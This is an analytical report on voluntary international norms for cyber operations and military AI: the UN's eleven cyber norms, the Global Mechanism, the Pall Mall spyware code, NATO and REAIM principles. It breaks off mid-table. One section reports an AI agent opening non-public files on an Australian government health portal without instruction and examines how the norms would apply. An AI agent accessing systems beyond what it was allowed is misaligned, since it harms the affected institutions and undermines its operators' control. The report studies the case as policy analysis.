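# Voluntary norms, confidence-building measures and standards for military AI and cyber operations

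## What voluntary measures are and why states use them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from recruitment and surveillance to choosing targets, and many states use cyber operations to enter, spy on or damage one another's systems. General international law covers both activities. The UN Charter restricts the use of force between states. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions when they attack. But no treaty deals specifically with military AI or with cyber operations between states.

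Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Turkish news outlet Anews notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that international humanitarian law already applies to them. But states have no protocol that sets specific prohibitions and limits on these weapons, as they do for mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Without one, each state largely decides for itself how much human control the general rules require.

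The position on cyber operations is similar. In July 2025 a UN working group open to all member states finished four years of talks by reaffirming that international law applies in cyberspace, according to *UN Norms*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. States have also agreed a binding UN convention on cybercrime, but it leaves espionage and military operations by governments to general international law.

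Instead of treaties, states have adopted voluntary norms, confidence-building measures, technical standards and statements of how existing law applies. Many governments regard these as second best. States with strong militaries and advanced AI are more cautious about new law, and some oppose it, according to the Just Security article *AI in the Military Domain*. The alternative to treaties is incremental clarification, in which states use statements, practice, norms and standards to gradually specify what existing rules require.

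### The four instruments

A voluntary norm is a stated expectation of how states should behave. It creates no legal duty of its own. The eleven norms for conduct in cyberspace that UN experts agreed on in 2015 are the best-known set in this field.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a hotline, a notice or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of one state misreading another. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the scholar Marie-France Desjardins's division of CBMs into four areas: information-sharing and communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. The report distinguishes CBMs, which a state can adopt without giving up any weapons, from arms control, in which states agree not to develop,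 field or use a weapon or some feature of it.

A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure against which a product, process or organisation can be checked, such as a common method for testing target-recognition software. A clarifying statement of law is an account by one or more governments of what existing rules require in a new setting, for example whether an operation that only disables a hospital's computers counts as an attack under IHL.

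| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How others check compliance | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norm | States, in a joint text | Nobody in law; endorsers take on a political commitment | Self-reporting, public criticism | Needs fresh agreement, no ratification |
| Confidence-building measure | One state alone, or several together | Usually nobody in law, though some sit inside binding agreements | Largely by use: the notice arrives or it does not | Quickly, if the partners agree |
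| Technical standard | Standards bodies, armed forces, industry experts | Nobody, until a law, contract or purchasing rule requires it | Tests, audits, certification | By periodic revision |
| Clarifying statement of law | One state or a group | Creates no new duty; the underlying law already binds | Comparison of conduct with the stated position; protests and courts | Its makers can revise it at any time |
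| Treaty | Negotiating states | The states that join | Whatever machinery the parties write in, from none to inspections | Slowly: amendment or a new protocol, then ratification |

Voluntary measures and treaties differ sharply in legal force but less in how well compliance can be checked. RUSI calls the lack of accountability the chief problem for cyber norms, because states have no agreed way to verify them and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. A treaty does not by itself solve this problem. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) binds its parties, but Anews reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that procedural disagreements at the November 2026 review conference kept them from reviewing its implementation.

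Voluntary texts can also be slow to update, even though they don't need ratification. According to RUSI, states discussed two more norms in the UN cyber talks after 2015 but adopted neither, so the agreed set still does not account for cloud computing or AI.

### What the measures are meant to prevent

Inadvertent escalation is the unintended worsening of a conflict through accident or misreading. Suppose two navies patrol disputed waters, and one sends out an uncrewed boat that can fire on its own. The radio link fails, the boat's software classifies a patrol vessel from the other navy as a threat, and the boat opens fire. The government that sent the boat cannot recall it and may not know why it fired. The other government has to guess whether the shot was a deliberate signal or a fault. If it decides the shot was deliberate and fires back, the two countries are in a fight that neither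 intended.

The case is hypothetical, but CNAS raises each of its elements. It also concedes that human forces cause the same problem. For example, troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 because news of a signed peace treaty had not yet reached them. With autonomous systems, it can also be unclear whether any person intended the act.

Speed makes the doubt more dangerous. Chinese writers have imagined a battlefield "singularity", and American writers "hyperwar", in which combat becomes too fast for humans to control and commanders hand decisions to machines to keep up. A small mistake could then spread before anyone had time to stop it. Competition adds to the danger, because a government that expects its rival to field a system first has a reason to cut its own testing short. Machine learning is particularly hard to use for early warning of nuclear attack, because it generally needs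 many examples and almost no data exist on such attacks.

Part of the CNAS analysis is out of date. In 2021 its researchers judged that no AI system could follow the kind of broad guidance officers receive, such as defending a claim without starting a war, but current language models routinely work from loosely worded instructions. The points about speed, rushed testing and lost communications do not depend on that judgement. Governments have also taken up the concern. A resolution that 156 states supported in a UN committee in November 2025 listed "miscalculations, lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among the risks of autonomous weapons, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

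Cyber operations raise the problem in another form, because they depend on secrecy. An operator who announces an intrusion loses access to the network. A victim that finds hostile code in a power company's network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to collect information or to prepare a blackout. Attribution, the finding that a particular actor carried out an operation, is also often doubtful, because intruders can work through proxies and through machines in other countries. A government may therefore misjudge both who acted and what they intended.

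Voluntary measures appeal to states in this position partly because rivals can accept a hotline or a statement of good practice without giving up a capability or trusting each other. A more defensible reason is flexibility. CNAS points out that governments around 1900 foresaw the dangers of air-delivered weapons and poison gas fairly well but still wrote rules that often did not suit the weapons as they matured. States can revise a voluntary text without ratification, which makes it easier to correct rules that turn out not to suit the weapons.

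States also use voluntary measures out of self-interest. According to RUSI, no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, UN talks routinely leave out espionage, and some Western governments were content with an impasse over the law of armed conflict because it preserved their freedom of action. States may choose a voluntary text because it is the most that rivals can accept or because it requires nothing of them, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the text alone.

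### Voting and consensus

The UN General Assembly's voting rules partly explain why so much of its output is voluntary. Disarmament drafts go first to its First Committee, on disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly, where every member state has one vote. According to Just Security, they need a simple majority under Article 18 of the UN Charter. The same article requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which recent texts on military AI and autonomous weapons would have reached. The Assembly adopted its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). A month earlier, the First Committee had approved a wider text on military AI by 166 to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, as the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose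 UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The CCW's 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the November 2026 conference, the parties gave their experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. The Singapore broadcaster CNA attributes this to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

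Strong military powers prefer consensus because it lets them block any outcome that goes against their interests. Just Security says this is why many of them want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW. An Assembly resolution on such a subject does not bind the states that vote against it, but a majority can use one to open a new forum, set its mandate and start drafting without them. Russia has said it would accept a UN dialogue on military AI if the dialogue ran on consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which also decides by consensus. The United States stayed away from the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026 and calls any UN role in deciding the future of AI a violation of sovereignty. China voted for the military AI resolution and supports a new UN process, although Just Security expects it to be wary of anything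 that would soon limit its own forces.

There is still a serious case for consensus. A treaty does not change the arsenals of leading developers that refuse to join it, and Just Security suggests that a promise of consensus might persuade the United States and Russia to negotiate. But talks then move only as fast as the most reluctant participant allows. The UN cyber talks also run on consensus, and their results, like the CCW's, tend to be texts that no major power objects to signing.

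### Where confidence-building came from

Confidence-building began as a Cold War response to the fear of accidental war. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in June 1963. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their warships and provided for regular consultation. Thirty-five states, including the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, formalised the idea in the *Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), concluded at Helsinki on 1 August. Each participant undertook to notify all the others of major manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and to invite observers on a voluntary, bilateral basis. The *Final Act* states that the notification measure "rests upon a voluntary basis", so RUSI is mistaken in describing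 Helsinki as a binding agreement.

Governments on both sides had something to gain. *The Helsinki Final Act* (SHR Monitor, 2026) recounts that the Warsaw Pact had promoted a European security conference since the 1950s as a way to fix the continent's existing order, which is why NATO countries at first opposed it. The smaller European countries pressed for the military measures, which both alliances could accept because nobody had to disband a unit or cancel an exercise. Compliance was also observable, since an army cannot easily hide 25,000 troops on the move, and a missing notice would itself have been a warning. Above all, the states exchanging notices feared attack from each other and knew that a misjudged exercise could end in nuclear war.

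A British minister told Parliament that NATO members had given notice of seven exercises by January 1976, including every major one above the threshold (Hansard, 1976). This is evidence that NATO governments kept the undertaking, but it is much harder to establish whether the notices ever prevented a clash. RUSI credits the Cold War measures with reducing the risk of miscalculation but doubts that they transfer to cyber operations, because prior notice defeats the purpose of an operation, most states exchanging information are not potential enemies, and no one expects an attack to threaten national survival. Military AI is arguably closer to the Helsinki conditions because ships, aircraft and exercises remain visible, even though the software directing them is not.

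### Timeline

Russia proposed a binding UN agreement on information security in 1998. UN expert groups on the subject began work in 2004 and agreed reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, the last of which included the eleven norms. The CCW set up its expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016. Working groups on cyber security open to all UN members ran from 2019 to 2021 and from 2021 to July 2025, when states agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI met in 2023, 2024 and February 2026. The First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), and the Assembly adopted the latest in the series on 1 December 2025. Informal UN exchanges on military AI took place on 15–17 June 2026. Arab News reported on 5 September 2026 that the CCW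 experts had agreed on a text (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In October 2026, 163 states backed a further First Committee resolution. The CCW review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate that runs to 2028.

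## The eleven UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on eleven norms for how states should use information and communications technologies (ICT), the UN's usual term for what others call cyber. The norms are lettered (a) to (k), and each is a sentence or two on what states "should" do. The table condenses the wording in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* and groups the norms by what a state would have to do.

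| Kind of conduct | Norm | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | (f) | Do not unlawfully damage or impair critical infrastructure that serves the public |
| Refrain | (k) | Do not harm other states' computer emergency response teams or use your own for attacks |
| Act for other states | (a) | Cooperate on measures that make the use of ICT more stable and secure |
| Act for other states | (b) | After an incident, weigh all relevant information, including how hard attribution is |
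| Act for other states | (c) | Do not knowingly allow your territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts |
| Act for other states | (d) | Exchange information and help prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of ICT |
| Act for other states | (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| Act at home | (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
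| Act at home | (g) | Protect your own critical infrastructure |
| Act at home | (i) | Keep the supply chain sound; seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| Act at home | (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies |

Norm (c) is hard to place in any such grouping because it is worded as a prohibition, but a later expert group, the sixth GGE, interpreted it as a set of steps to take when another state complains. The group's guidance, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), is the closest thing the norms have to an official commentary.

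### What the central norms mean

Norm (f) covers critical infrastructure, the systems on which a society's vital functions depend. Each state decides for itself what to include. The experts gave health care, energy, water, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections as examples. The norm applies only to operations "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law" that intentionally damage infrastructure or impair its service to the public. A wartime operation against a power station that is a lawful military target therefore falls outside it. Code that an intruder leaves in a power company's network for later use arguably falls outside it too, since the code damages nothing until someone triggers it. Governments also disagree about what international law forbids below the level of armed force, so they disagree about which operations the norm covers.

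Norm (k) concerns computer emergency response teams, which detect intrusions, warn others and help victims recover. A state should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised teams or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad. The two parts depend on each other, because a team that takes part in attacks gives others a reason to attack it. Such a team would also lose its usefulness, because teams in different countries send each other technical details of intrusions and would stop if they suspected a foreign team of passing the material to its government's hackers. Unlike norm (f), norm (k) is not explicitly limited to unlawful operations. But the 2021 experts remarked that none of the norms seeks to prohibit conduct that international law otherwise permits, so it is unclear how far the two norms differ on this point.

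Under norm (c), a state should take reasonable steps within its capacity to stop an internationally wrongful act if it knows, or another government tells it in good faith, that someone is using its territory to commit one. This includes attacks that only pass through its networks. A state that lacks the means can ask other states or companies for help. The experts say the affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes, which should acknowledge receipt and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. Notifying a state does not accuse it of having carried out the act, and acknowledging a notification does not concede that the complaint is correct. The experts do not expect a state to monitor all ICT activity on its territory.

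Norm (h) covers malicious activity against critical infrastructure. A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from a victim state, and to requests to curb such activity coming from its own territory. It should offer whatever help is reasonably available, but it is not expected to guarantee a result. The experts recommended common templates, so that the requesting state provides the details the other side needs and the responding state specifies what help it can give and when.

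Under norm (j), states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or equipment that an intruder can exploit, and should share information on available remedies. The experts suggested legal protection for security researchers and rules to curb the trade in vulnerabilities. Intelligence agencies also look for vulnerabilities and sometimes keep them for their own operations. The norm does not mention this practice, but the experts suggested that states adopt impartial frameworks for deciding how to handle vulnerabilities.

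### How states made the norms and kept them

The first GGE, in 2004, ended without agreement, which RUSI attributes to opposition from the United States. The second agreed in 2010 on a short programme of work on norms, confidence-building and, at the insistence of the South African expert, help for states with weaker defences. The third expanded on these subjects in 2013, and the fourth wrote the eleven norms in 2015. The General Assembly then adopted a consensus resolution calling on all UN members to be guided by the 2015 report, which made the report a political commitment of the whole membership.

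A fifth group ended in 2017 without a report. The following year the Assembly set up two bodies with overlapping tasks. Russia sponsored an open-ended working group (OEWG) in which any UN member could take part. The United States led the effort to create a sixth GGE, according to Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace*. Brazil chaired this group of 25 states, which included all five permanent members of the Security Council. Both bodies finished in the first half of 2021 and reaffirmed the norms by consensus. The OEWG had a mandate to change the rules "if necessary" (UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group*), but it left the list unchanged.

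A second working group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, met from 2021 until it adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states again reaffirmed the eleven norms and elaborated on some of them. Under norm (i), for example, they endorsed security by design, which means building protection into a product from the start, and said governments should encourage makers to put security ahead of speed to market. The Assembly endorsed the report without a vote on 1 December 2025.

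The list has therefore lasted a decade without amendment in bodies where any participant could have blocked its renewal. This is good evidence that governments find the text acceptable, but much weaker evidence that the norms restrain anyone, because a government gives up very little by reaffirming a voluntary text.

### The Global Mechanism

The permanent Global Mechanism meets for two weeks a year, one for a plenary of all member states and one for two thematic groups. A review conference, held every five years from 2030, can change the number and scope of the groups. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists five subjects in the mechanism's mandate: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building.

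The first thematic group deals with specific security challenges and the second with capacity-building. States created them because long statements in the working group's plenaries had left little room for technical discussion, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The groups meet informally, and government-nominated experts can brief them. They can send draft recommendations to the plenary, which decides by consensus.

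Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chairs the Mechanism for 2026 and 2027. Delegates elected her by acclamation on 30 March 2026, at a session where Russia voiced concerns about the process (Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026)). López named Australia and Egypt as co-facilitators of the first thematic group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as co-facilitators of the second. At the July plenary, Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all member states should elect the co-facilitators or appoint them by explicit consensus, according to the meeting summary in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

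The dispute over outside organisations matters more for the norms. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part in 2026 drew an objection from at least one state, and that Russia alone objected to 43. A single objection keeps an organisation out, and the objecting state need not give a reason. According to *Всемирный механизм в действии*, an article in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, Russia says it blocked organisations with a record of politicised assessments, and European states rejected some Russian applicants. Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that many of the excluded organisations respond to incidents or run networks. Governments that want to discuss how vulnerability reporting or emergency response works in practice will have fewer practitioners to ask.

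The first plenary, on 20–24 July 2026, adopted a two-year agenda and covered all five subjects. Delegates raised ransomware, attacks on undersea cables, commercial intrusion tools and AI that automates the search for vulnerabilities. On norms, Kommersant reports that Russia and several other states still want new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, want them to remain voluntary. The dispute continued in the First Committee in October, where France and Ukraine criticized a Russian draft resolution on the Mechanism and Russia defended its wording as neutral (PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*).

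López spent the autumn preparing the thematic groups, assembling a pool of experts and circulating guiding questions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7–11 December 2026. Until then the Mechanism's results were mostly procedural, as is common for a body in its first year. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* raises a more lasting concern. It attributes the temporary working groups' agreements to their expiry dates, which forced delegations to settle on a text before the session ran out. A permanent forum spares states from arguing about what comes next, but it also lets them put off a decision for another year.

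### The voluntary checklist

The norms are so general that officials are unsure how to follow them. The second working group therefore drafted a Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions, which the UN General Assembly published in 2024 as an annex to the group's third progress report. The checklist lists actions under each norm, some for states to take at home and others to take with other states.

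The boxes for norm (c) closely follow the 2021 guidance. A state should act within its capacity to end wrongful activity on its territory, have a way to make and answer requests for help, and follow the exchange of notification and acknowledgement. For norm (f), a state should decide which sectors it considers critical, cooperate on infrastructure that serves several countries, and ensure that its own operations abroad are consistent with the norm and subject to review and oversight. The box on operations abroad is the most demanding because it applies to the agencies that carry out cyber operations, but a government can tick it without publishing the review procedure or disclosing whether an operation has ever failed it. Norm (g), on protecting one's own infrastructure, has the longest list, and eleven of its boxes come from an older Assembly resolution.

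None of these boxes sets a deadline or requires evidence, and nobody checks the answers. RUSI calls the checklist a low baseline of minimal requirements, such as acknowledging receipt of a message, and the text supports that description. Still, a government with no response team and no cybercrime law can use the list to see what it lacks and to ask donors for specific help.

States could not agree on a final version of the checklist, and in July 2025 they passed it to the Global Mechanism "with a view to its finalization". It had become part of a dispute in which Russia, Iran and Cuba argued that the talks overemphasised implementation at the expense of new, legally binding rules, while EU countries and others wanted to apply the existing norms first. Among regional organisations, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its own checklist in February 2025, and the African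 Union is working on guidelines.

Few governments have publicly explained how they carry out the norms. Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom have published papers linking national measures to particular norms. Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers to UNIDIR's national survey on implementation. This information comes from *A UN Effect* (Pawlak, 2026), a study for the European think tank Interface.

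### New norms inside and outside the UN

States accepted in 2015, and have repeated since, that they could add norms over time, but they have not added any. RUSI records two proposals that failed in the working-group talks. They concerned access to information technology and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes in response to another state's wrongful act. The 2025 report still describes proposals for new norms as under discussion. The 2021 experts took note of an international code of conduct from China, Russia and four Central Asian states but did not adopt any of it.

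RUSI suggests two new norms. Under the first, states would refrain in peacetime from planting malware in other countries' infrastructure for later use, which would fill the gap in norm (f). Under the second, states would not steal intellectual property through cyber operations for commercial gain, a pledge that the United States and China made to each other in 2015. RUSI concedes that agreement on new norms will have to wait for a different political environment. The wait is likely to be long, because both proposals concern operations that the major powers regard as useful.

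Smaller groups have had more freedom to propose norms. In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a panel of former officials and experts that the Netherlands helped to fund, proposed that neither states nor private actors should intentionally and substantially damage the "public core" of the internet. By this it meant the shared systems, such as routing and domain names, that keep the whole network available. RUSI dismisses the commission's proposals as marginal or redundant. The commission was not an intergovernmental body and published its norm as a recommendation, so the norm has no list of state signatories. In 2021, however, the UN experts named "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as an example of critical infrastructure under norm (f). The substance of the proposal thus entered the UN framework as an interpretation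 of an existing norm, without any state having to accept a twelfth.

France and the United Kingdom launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 out of concern about companies that sell spyware and other intrusion tools to governments. Norm (i) already calls on states to seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but it does not address how to treat a licensed company that sells to a police force. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) gives governments guidance on developing, buying, transferring and using such tools, and describes itself as "voluntary and non-binding".

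The French Foreign Ministry's *Communiqué conjoint de la France et du Royaume-Uni* counted 21 governments supporting the Pall Mall Process code at the Paris conference in April 2025. ThreatCluster's *Pall Mall Process Launched to Address Spyware Abuse Globally* (2026), an automated news summary, gives 27, but it also misdates the launch by more than two years, so 21 is the safer figure. Lawfare, a law and security publication, notes that the code has fewer and less diverse supporters than the 2024 declaration. Cyprus and the United Arab Emirates, which have drawn criticism over spyware, did not endorse the code, and Spain and Israel endorsed neither text. Israel and India, where vendors of these tools are based, were still not taking part in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse*. The code may improve how its supporters buy such tools, but it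 does not yet cover some of the main countries where the sellers are based.

In the 2025 UN text, states likewise proposed under norm (i) that the development, sale, export and use of commercial intrusion tools should be consistent with international law. They also insisted that measures against misuse should not prevent developing countries from obtaining these tools for lawful purposes. That reservation helps explain why the UN forum, which is open to all states, stopped at a general principle while a smaller group wrote a code.

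### The EU as a test of the norms' influence

Pawlak's study, published on 15 July 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out whether the norms influence what governments do. He matched EU laws, policies and institutions to each of the eleven norms and found 55 measures inside the EU. He also collected examples of EU projects that help other countries apply the norms. A measure counted if it closely matched a norm's aims, even if its drafters had never heard of the norm. The study covers only EU-level measures, not those of the member states.

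The EU implemented the positive norms much better than the prohibitions. Protection of critical infrastructure was among the strongest areas. Implementation was most robust where EU legislation defines duties and gives a regulator the power to enforce them. But EU measures rarely mention the UN norms, so Pawlak calls most of the implementation implicit.

The study shows a good match between EU law and the norms, but it cannot show that the norms caused the match. The EU had its own reasons to regulate the security of power grids and digital products, including the smooth running of its internal market, and might have passed the same laws without a UN text. Part of the match may also reflect European influence on the norms. Pawlak describes a mechanism he calls alignment, in which states that helped write the norms projected their existing domestic practice onto the international level, and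 European governments sat on the expert groups. Better evidence of a UN effect would be a law whose drafting record cites a norm, or a measure that the EU had no domestic reason to adopt. EU measures rarely refer to the norms, which suggests that such cases are few.

The weak result on prohibitions partly reflects the study's focus on EU institutions. Member states keep control of foreign and security policy, and the agencies that might attack a foreign power grid belong to them, so the study leaves out most of the conduct that norms (f) and (k) are meant to prevent. Restraint is also harder to document than a new law, because an operation that never took place leaves no public record.

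Pawlak writes openly that showing states already carry out the norms helps to answer Russia and its partners when they argue that the present framework lacks practical relevance. This political use of the mapping is a reason to be careful with the word "implements", but not to distrust the list of 55 measures. The study does show that a government can meet most of the positive norms through ordinary cybersecurity law. The norms may be useful to a country without such law as a summary of what others have found worth doing.

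### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. The company told the Australian government in September. For this example, we assume that the agent ran on servers in the United States and that no government directed it.

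Norm (c), on territory, would have required nothing of the United States in June. It applies to states that "knowingly" allow wrongful acts, and a government that had not heard of the access could not have knowingly allowed it. Once Australia knew, in September, it could have notified Washington. The United States should then have acknowledged the notice and made reasonable efforts to help establish the facts, neither of which would have meant accepting blame. The experts expected the affected state to trace an intrusion and alert the state it came from. Here the company informed the victim directly, and the US government might have found out after both of them.

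The phrase "internationally wrongful act" raises a deeper difficulty. In international law it means conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches that state's obligations. The actions of a company's software, taken without any government's orders, do not obviously qualify. The 2021 experts wrote that a state should not permit a "non-State actor" to commit such acts from its territory, but they did not explain how a purely private act could be one. If the term covers only acts attributable to a state, norm (c) did not apply to the portal case.

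Norm (h), on assistance, depends on two other conditions. First, the target must be critical infrastructure. Australia could easily meet this condition, since each state draws up its own list and the experts give health care as an example. Second, the act must be "malicious", which the experts did not define. If an agent opened the files while pursuing a task that nobody meant to be hostile, the two governments could reasonably disagree about whether the act was malicious. If they agreed that it was, the United States should have responded to a request for help, but OpenAI would have held the most useful evidence, the agent's activity logs. The norm places no expectations on OpenAI, so Washington would have had to rely on its domestic law or on the company's cooperation.

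The disclosure norm, (j), also applies only in part. If the agent got in through a flaw in the portal's software, Australia should have shared the remedy with other countries using the same product, and both governments should have encouraged whoever found the flaw to report it. But the norm covers flaws, not incidents such as this access, and it sets no deadline for a developer to tell a victim what its system has done. The gap between June and September was therefore not contrary to any of the eleven norms.

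Norm (b) would have been the most useful in June. If Australian officials had found the intrusion themselves, they might have seen only that someone working through American servers had opened files in a government health system. Under the norm, states should weigh the context and the difficulty of attribution, and the experts warned that an activity's origin may not be enough to attribute it to a state. Both points would have been sound guidance against treating the access as American espionage.

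The norms were written with governments, criminals and terrorists in mind, so they are a poor fit for a commercial AI system that enters a foreign government's files without being told to. When states discussed AI in 2025, they treated it as a tool for writing malware or producing deepfakes, and as something that itself needs protection, but did not consider a commercial system acting without instructions. The nearest provision is in the guidance to norm (i), under which states may require makers of ICT products to build in safety and security. The United States could apply that to AI developers, but only through a new or existing law.

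States could extend the norms without adding a twelfth by agreeing that norm (c) covers serious intrusions by privately operated AI systems, and that a government that learns of one should promptly tell the affected state. This could push governments to monitor all private computing on their territory, which the 2021 experts expressly ruled out, but limiting the expectation to incidents a developer has already discovered would address much of that concern. This would depend on national rules requiring developers to report such incidents to their own government. Australia is well placed to raise the proposal because it co-facilitates the thematic group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure.

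## Voluntary principles for military AI and who has endorsed them

Military AI has no equivalent of the eleven cyber norms, a single list that every UN member has accepted. Since 2021 governments have written five main sets of principles: one within NATO, one in a declaration led by the United States, and three at the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Separately, UN General Assembly resolutions have arranged discussions among states but set few expectations of their own. The five sets of principles are broadly similar in content and differ mainly in how precise they are and which governments back them.

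### What each text asks of a state

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Five of them closely follow the ethical principles that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020, and NATO added lawfulness. Under the reliability principle, allies are to give each AI application an explicit, well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its life, partly through NATO or national certification. Under governability, they are to keep the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

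The United States announced its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. Its ten measures give more practical detail than the NATO principles. It says states should carry out legal reviews and have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons. They should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and avoid automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. If a system keeps learning after its release, states should monitor it to make sure its critical safety features have not degraded. Endorsing states also agree to make their commitment public.

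The first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a "call to action" that mostly described problems its supporters agreed on. They recognised that armed forces may be at a disadvantage if they adopt AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing. They invited states to draw up national frameworks and principles but did not prescribe the contents.

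The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a *Blueprint for Action* with firmer language. It affirms that humans remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. It also calls for measures to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and commits its supporters to further discuss testing protocols, national oversight and training.

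The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, produced 20 principles. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, signatories affirmed human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command and control. They also agreed to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". Other principles cover risk assessment, robust testing, and training for personnel who operate the systems.

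| Text | Human responsibility | Testing | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | Clear human responsibility; appropriate judgement and care | Across the whole life cycle, within a defined use | No provision |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Use within a responsible human chain of command; senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Rigorous, across the life cycle, with monitoring of systems that keep learning | In the February version, dropped from the final one |
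| The Hague, 2023 | Safeguards and human oversight | Warning against adoption without enough testing | No provision |
| Seoul, 2024 | Humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines | Further discussion of testing protocols | Human control over all actions critical to a decision on use |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility over AI-powered weapons; clear chains of command | Robust testing and risk assessment | None reported |

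The nuclear provision is an example of drafters trading content for support. The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration called on states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already made that commitment in 2022. The final version left the provision out, and the Seoul text restored it. In December 2025, however, all three governments voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations record of the vote.

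All five texts keep people responsible for what military AI does, but none specifies what a person has to do before an attack. Suppose an air force buys software that scans drone video and marks vehicles as probable rocket launchers, and an officer approves or rejects each mark. Under the NATO principles, the air force would define this use, test the software for it and keep a way to turn it off. Under the Political Declaration, it would also put a senior official in charge, train the officer not to defer to the software, and document the data and design so that defence staff could audit them. The A Coruña signatories would tell one another how they oversee such tools, where security allows.

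These texts do not set a limit on how many civilian lorries the software may mistake for launchers, or a minimum time for the officer to look at each target. One air force could allow five minutes per target and another ten seconds, and both could claim in good faith to meet every principle. The texts also do not provide for anyone outside the endorsing government to see the test results. The principles are a useful list of questions for a defence ministry to answer, but an outsider can rarely tell from them whether the answers are adequate.

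### Who has endorsed them

The table gives the number of governments that support each text and the positions of the three largest military powers. Voting for a General Assembly resolution on military AI is a weaker commitment than endorsing principles, because these resolutions mainly arrange reports and meetings.

| Text | Date | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
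| NATO principles | October 2021 | 30 allies, now 32 | Accepted as an ally | Not a member | Not a member |
| The Hague call to action | February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
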